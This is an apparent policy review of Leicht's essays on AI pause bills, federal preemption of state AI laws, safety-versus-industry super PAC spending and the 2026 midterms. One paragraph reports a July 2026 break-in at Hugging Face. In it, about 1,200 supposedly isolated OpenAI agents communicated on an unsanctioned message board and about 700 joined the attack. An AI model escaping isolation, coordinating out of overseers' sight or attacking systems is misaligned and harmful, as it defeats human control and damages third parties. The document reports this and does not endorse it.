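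The bill's sponsors rely on the export clause to prevent this. Leicht finds it inadequate because supply chains can move and other countries can pool the chips they already have. A commenter at the magazine Asterisk was more impressed, and argued that the export controls make the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". The clause also covers resale within and between foreign countries, so it would reach some chips that have already left the US. But it would not shut down chips already running in foreign data centers or stop China from making its own chips.

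Some pause advocates defend the bill as a way to make milder proposals look reasonable, which is the helpful form of the radical flank effect. Leicht replies that no milder version exists. He says that moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin had recently proposed an AI bill, but it dealt with military uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Leicht also believes that a partial pause makes a catastrophe more likely, unlike compromise in climate policy, where even a small cut in emissions helps.

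Leicht's alternative has three steps. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, and hire staff who can use the information. They would then develop a closely supervised market of independent auditors to check whether companies keep their promises. Where the audits found failures that companies had no incentive to fix, legislators would write narrow rules. He believes governments could do this within months to years if a fight over AI in the presidential primaries does not interfere.

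### The replies from pause advocates

Pause advocates object that Leicht misunderstands what a pause is for. They say they want time to make AI safer, while he treats a pause as a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures. Leicht conceded that he had not developed this part of his argument well, and elaborated on it. He said a pause would frighten the investors who pay for new data centers, and AI companies would shrink. Governments and companies would still know that advanced AI was possible, so they would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to avoid a pause movement's attention. This argument is plausible for a long pause that bankrupts companies, but weaker for a short one.

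Pause advocates also care less about the conditions Leicht wants to preserve. They expect AI that does research without human help to speed up progress far more than spare hardware could. They think competition makes companies hurry, and that it does not matter which country leads if the race ends in extinction. Leicht did not answer these objections. Their strength depends on how likely a catastrophe is under current methods, and he has not given his own estimate.

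Pause advocates expect the national security establishment to oppose a national pause so strongly that the president would either veto the bill or seek an international agreement first. Leicht answered that this requires officials to have a very particular amount of power, enough to delay a popular law for months or years but not enough to kill it. He also doubted that a movement able to win 60 senators would fail to win over the president.

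Pause advocates similarly object that Leicht seems to assume the safety movement will be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its details, which they consider unlikely. They argue that stopping AI is an obvious idea, so a movement that adopted it without much help from safety advocates would probably have done so with none. They also think a pause is such a large demand that it could pass only if politicians understood the danger, and those politicians would want a version that works.

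Leicht replied that he is worried about the position of safety advocates, not about the anti-AI movement in general, which he agreed will grow whatever anyone in AI safety does. But he thinks safety advocates could damage their own credibility by joining it and still fail to win demanding provisions such as a treaty. His answer makes the scenario more plausible, since a small group can easily hurt itself even if it can't direct a large one. But it does not show that staying out would protect safety advocates. The public may connect the two causes anyway, because the bill quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on AI wiping out humanity.

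Leicht does not say what should happen if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build. Pause advocates consider this the main weakness of his three steps, because audits are partly meant to find such systems. "Surgical" rules might cover a single faulty model, but they would not help if auditors concluded that nobody knew how to make the next generation safe.

Mowshowitz's position comes closer to filling this gap. In March he thought it was too early to pause, but he wanted governments to prepare the technology and diplomacy for a pause, along with enough oversight to know when one is needed. He also addressed Dean Ball's objection that a pause would give more power to a government that is itself racing to deploy AI. Mowshowitz agreed that heavy-handed government control could be worse than carrying on as now, but he thought the current course would probably end badly, which justified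 some risk. He noted that waiting has a drawback too, because AI companies gain political power as the economy comes to depend on them.

Others who share the movement's fears also had doubts about the moratorium. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post that predates the bill's introduction, calls Sanders's concerns very serious but suggests that a moratorium in 2026 might leave the country worse off.

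### Whether a shock changes the politics

Pause advocates are relying on the political climate to change, and many expect an accident to change it. A year earlier, in *Against Wake-Up Calls* (March 2025), Leicht had criticised people who propose unpopular policies and count on a future shock to make them popular.

Leicht thought a useful shock might never come, because safeguards could stop small-scale misuse and let through only the most determined attackers. Near-misses rarely make national news, and job losses might build up too slowly to cause alarm in any one month. People might also fail to connect a disaster with AI. If investigators took months to find AI's role in a cyberattack, governments would already have tightened network security and moved on.

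A shock might also draw attention to the wrong issue. A deepfake that disrupted an election would bring new experts into the debate, few of them interested in catastrophic risk. Leicht thought the first shock would matter most, because politicians would take their positions then and be slow to change them. He compared a misdirected response to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that German forces went around in 1940.

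Leicht's remedies were better methods for identifying AI's part in a disaster, and alliances with unions and AI ethics researchers, so that the safety movement could benefit from whichever issue gained public attention. The proposed alliance with unions is hard to reconcile with his 2026 warning against an alliance built partly on fears about jobs. The safety movement could perhaps work with unions without asking them to support a pause, but Leicht does not say which kinds of cooperation he would accept.

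AI agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whereas Leicht had feared attacks by human criminals using AI as a tool. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. AI's role was therefore obvious, and the incident also drew attention to the loss of human control, the safety movement's greatest worry.

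*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes Altman as calling what happened "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". He said that OpenAI had paused training on the models concerned and might have to slow development while society prepared. By 28 July, 1,095 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter asking for the means to control the pace of AI development. About 4% of the three companies' combined workforce signed, including close to 10% of Anthropic's employees, according to figures in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

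In September an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which cites a New York Times report. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

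Sanders then unveiled a stronger bill with Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, said that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

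Leicht had expected other causes to push catastrophic risk out of any popular pause proposal, yet the second bill addresses it far more directly than the first. But he was describing what happens when sponsors bargain for votes, and neither bill has reached that stage. Cappelletti thinks the new bill is unlikely to pass and notes that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The shock came and people understood it, but federal law did not change, so Leicht's advice not to rely on a shock has held up better than his reasons for it.

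### Slowing down without a pause

Three days after Amodei's call, Leicht and Singer answered questions about it for Carnegie in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Leicht said AI development was outpacing government oversight and even the companies' own safety measures, which "keep failing". In March he had described the AI revolution as "going better than we had any right to hope for".

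Leicht set out what a slowdown would require. Companies would have to agree on a standard, which might limit models' capabilities or the share of computing power used to develop new ones. They would also need a way to check compliance, and he thought the most obvious was to place independent evaluators inside each company with access to its models and records. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to cooperation, make the agreement binding and eventually extend it abroad. He expected little help from Trump and thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. Scott Singer, his colleague at Carnegie, added that the science of verifying such promises is still young.

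Leicht is clearly more worried about the danger than he was. His policy views have changed less, since he explains how a slowdown could work without quite calling for one, and the evaluators resemble the auditors in his earlier plan. But the new scheme has a problem he pointed out in March, which is that American companies would slow down first and other countries would join later, if at all. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering" within days, though Singer thinks Beijing may reconsider if Chinese models start to show dangerous behaviour. Leicht could answer that a slower industry keeps its investors and can speed up again, while a moratorium might destroy it, but he does not make that argument in the article.

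Events that autumn also weakened Leicht's claim that no moderates stood to gain from the radicals' demands. Company leaders now favoured a slowdown, a milder measure than a pause, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described "industry and government calls for a pause" as the background to the second bill. There is little sign that the March bill caused this change. Altman attributed the new concern to the break-in, and Amodei has kept his distance from pause advocates.

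On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but maintained that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the announcement but thought it fell well short. Lifland argued that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement.

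Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan answers part of Leicht's objection to a national pause, because the US would not stay stopped while others caught up. But it depends on the government being able to restart development if talks fail. The March bill would make that difficult, since only another act of Congress could lift its moratorium.

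## The dispute over a federal AI law and campaign money

Even if safety advocates should neither build a mass movement nor campaign for a pause, they still need allies. Leicht first discussed how to find them in "Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch", published on 24 February 2025, a week after the first essay in his series. In the subtitle, he argued that a field with more varied institutions and ideas "could take more chances and be less strategically vulnerable".

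That November he wrote about possible partners outside the field, after attending The Curve, a Berkeley conference that drew safety advocates, AI company researchers and "accelerationists", who want AI developed fast and with few rules. Much of the private talk there was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Under a proposed "grand bargain", safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier AI, and accelerationists would be rid of the state laws they detest. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht called such a deal "fundamentally good". He argued that the two camps should settle while they could, because both took AI's potential seriously and he expected both to lose influence as AI politics grew uglier from 2026. The obstacle was distrust left over from SB 1047. He asked each side to stop treating the other's defeat as a goal, and to think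 twice before using a super PAC against people who shared most of its beliefs about the technology.

### What Washington offered in exchange for state laws

In March 2026, the White House proposed in a four-page outline for Congress that states no longer be allowed to regulate AI development or penalise developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The outline opposed any new federal body to regulate AI and contained no transparency requirement.

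In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz liked parts of the plan, especially a section against government pressure on what AI systems may say. But he thought the plan was largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and that it put "essentially nothing" in their place. He might accept a well-written bill that exempted state laws on frontier risks. His objection was therefore to the terms, and his view of those was fairly close to Leicht's, since Leicht's bargain also required real federal rules.

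A much bigger offer came on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted feedback before formally introducing a bill, according to their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call (2026).

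The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws, from which the draft takes most of its structure. Large developers' safety frameworks would have to cover models they use only internally, and incident reports would be due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to hire a licensed outside auditor to check whether it had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year.

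In return, for three years states could not make or enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still have general laws that also apply to AI, and laws on how companies offer and use AI after release. The ban would be far narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, but its exact scope is disputed because no earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

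In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording (Bullock, 2026). He cites a Supreme Court case over a California ban on selling certain pig meat. The Court struck down the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law reserves to federal regulators. Bullock thinks the draft federal law would almost certainly override the three frontier safety laws, a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and a California law on disclosing training data. State laws on chatbot safety for children might survive, but by the logic of the meat case, one might be struck down if a company could obey it only by training its model differently.

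### Whether the draft was a good deal

In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay covering these disputes, Leicht says he liked the draft. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened CAISI. He thought it would also have brought real losses, but that a safety coalition should at least have been torn over whether to support it.

Bullock supplies much of the detail behind this view, and credits Leicht with arguing that the federal government needs to start building its regulatory capacity now. The Illinois law shows why capacity matters. It makes companies hire auditors but gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors will compete for customers by being easy to deal with. CAISI could set minimum standards and take away a lenient auditor's licence. As an example of what happens without a statute,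 Bullock cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw a model from public use, with no process for the company to contest it. Leicht calls the resulting system "a licensing regime by executive fiat".

Yet Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He was less worried about it blocking existing state laws than about it blocking those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks would be greater and harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal framework that was good for 2026 could stay in place long after it had become inadequate. This is a serious answer to Leicht, who had argued in *A Moving Target* that AI rules go out of date quickly.

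Bullock also found gaps in the federal half. The draft did not make clear what a developer must do if an auditor found its precautions inadequate, and Leicht's own plan for audits has the same gap. The draft protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal.

### The alliance against preemption

Almost nobody defended the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Leicht was most interested in the safety groups, especially Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which he calls the premier safety advocacy group. ARI ran an advertising campaign against Trahan. By his account, the ads linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings but did not discuss what the draft would do for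 safety. He says one ad ended on a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht supported the draft, so he is not a neutral judge of ads against it. Bullock's analysis suggests that ARI had some reason to mention children, since the draft put some child safety laws at risk, but the draft's connection to school shootings is much weaker.

Leicht thinks two decisions explain the campaign. The safety groups believe they will get a better deal later than any offered now, because state laws keep passing and voters care more about AI each year. They also still depend on the left-right alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Such an alliance is good at blocking bills because its members need to agree only on what they oppose, but it can't easily make a trade. Child safety groups, unions and populists gain little from audits of frontier models, and Leicht says most of them would never trade state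 laws for such audits.

Leicht doubted that the draft would have passed anyway. He was bothered by the lesson for the next politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the safety groups on copyright, privacy or the economy. That politician might conclude that proposing a compromise earns "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it".

Bullock is more hopeful about the alliance. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the draft or go neutral if its sponsors made clear that it overrode only the three frontier safety laws. He thought child safety advocates would probably do the same. On this view, the allies object to losing their own laws, which a narrower bill would leave in place.

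The sponsors soon tried something close to it. On 23 July the same six members introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a machine-written summary of it, which differs from the June draft as follows:

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | frontier safety, plus jobs, education, research and more | frontier AI only |
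| State laws it would override | any that specifically regulate the development of an AI model | those that add duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Outside checks | licensed auditors every six months for large developers | yearly audits for large developers; ongoing assessment by licensed organisations for the very largest |

The new bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This partly answers the question of what happens when an audit finds something alarming. The bill expressly preserves states' powers to protect consumers and minors.

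These six politicians all stayed despite the backlash, which Leicht had feared would frighten politicians away, and they returned within seven weeks with a narrower bill. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving it. That supports the safety groups' belief that waiting gets a better deal, although Peters did not mention the ads, and criticism like Bullock's may have mattered more. Leicht could reply that we can't observe any politicians whom the backlash kept from coming forward. The bill has been in committee since the day it was introduced, and it will lapse in early January unless this Congress passes it.

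### Donors and the New York primary

*The Flood* applies the argument of "Unbundling" to political funding. Many employees of AI companies care deeply about safety and will become rich when their employers go public. Leicht expects some of them to spend heavily on politics, and he worries that only a handful of organisations will be able to take the money and that most of these share one strategy. ARI, for instance, is connected to Public First, the safety side's main super PAC network, which has significant backing from Anthropic.

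Its opponent is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its other large donors. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

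The two met head-on in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for the seat of the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, a figure on which news reports agree. They differ on the money behind him:

- West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gives about $11 million for Public First Action.
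- Stan gives about $15 million for Public First.
- City & State (2026), using Politico's count, gives about $18 million, which includes a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.
- Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the pro-safety super PACs together.

The "$19 million" in Leicht's essay matches the last of these figures, so it is the total for a whole camp, not what Public First alone spent.

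Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gives an unofficial count of 39% for Lasher and 35% for Bores. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and afterwards pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that the safety side had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

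Leicht concludes that concentrated spending is self-defeating. When one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to stop that candidate, both to keep an opponent out of Congress and to deny its rival a success story. The second network doesn't need to match the first's budget, because attention does much to counter the spending. The ensuing fight makes ads more expensive, enriches consultants, and leads other politicians to avoid AI as an issue. Leicht compares this pushback to homeostasis, the way a body corrects any change in its temperature.

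The New York race is weaker evidence for this than it looks. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports a third big spender, a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which put $10 million behind Lasher. Including that money, outside groups spent about as much to beat Bores or elect Lasher as the pro-safety groups spent on Bores. Bores was also running against Nadler's chosen successor, and lost by only about four points. The race therefore does not show that $8 million cancelled out $19 million. It is also unclear whether the money for Bores provoked the money against him. According to City & State, Leading the Future's affiliate began attacking him early in the race. His authorship of the RAISE Act would have been reason enough for the attacks.

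### Whether to concentrate the money

Leicht takes the case for a single large network seriously. Its defenders say that Democrats will write the rules for technology, and that no Democrat can win or govern while opposing unions, child safety groups and public opinion all at once. They conclude that safety donors should join that coalition and put all their money into it, because spreading money across rival groups would only fund arguments among allies.

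Political operatives also had a defensive reason to fight in New York. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and many lawmakers were then afraid to oppose it. Leaving Bores undefended would have let Leading the Future build the same reputation cheaply.

Leicht answers that political money is good for getting politicians to care about an issue, by finding a message that suits them and showing that it has support, but not for winning elections. Once politicians care, further money goes into election campaigns, where each extra million achieves less. He would rather have safety groups reach every kind of politician first. A right-wing populist might listen to a donor who worries about AI but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment, while a left-wing populist will avoid anyone tied to the labs.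 Any bill will need 60 votes in the Senate, so he wants the case for safety made "in all languages".

He advises future donors to write down their aims now and promise money in advance, so that new groups have time to hire respected operatives and test messages before the presidential primaries. Established foundations could pay the early costs. He concedes that good operatives won't take tactical orders from their funders, and that the new groups would sometimes fight each other in public. He welcomes these public disputes because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, and he thinks a field with open disagreements looks less like a coordinated influence campaign.

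That last point is weaker because, although the new groups would differ in message and party, much of their money would come from employees of the same few AI companies. Opponents could use that shared funding to link a dozen super PACs to one another, a problem Leicht himself had raised about protesters and experts. His plan is also in slight tension with *A Coalition For The Future*, which asked people to consolidate around shared beliefs. The two are compatible only if safety groups compete over messages and allies while agreeing on a few core rules for frontier AI. Leicht says there is "no stable ask" of that kind yet.

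### The midterms

In August 2026 Leicht expected the midterms to be fairly quiet on AI. *The Flood* had given one reason to expect this, saying that the spending fight was scaring candidates and that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand.

AI drew more attention in the campaign than Leicht had expected. On 3 November voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, the most they spent on any competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Data centers were the kind of cause Leicht had long expected to crowd out catastrophic risk.

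The results fit his view of money better. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that they were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), Molly White counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the vote, and the side that crypto and AI super PACs backed had lost nine of them. Most of their combined money came from crypto, however, and Republicans were losing close races across the country for reasons that had little to do with AI.

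The defeats also damaged the reputation that operatives had feared Leading the Future would gain. Fairshake could still advertise wins in 86 of its 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it reached that total by backing candidates in safe seats. It won only 10 of 18 competitive races, and Sherrod Brown is returning to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million for the general election into safe seats. Politicians have less reason to fear either network than they did in June, which weakens the defensive case for another fight like the one over Bores.

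Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans with money from either AI camp lost, including those on the safety side. A Democratic Congress may well offer safety groups a better bill than the one they fought in June. That bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and the safety groups will have fewer Republican allies in Congress to help secure them.
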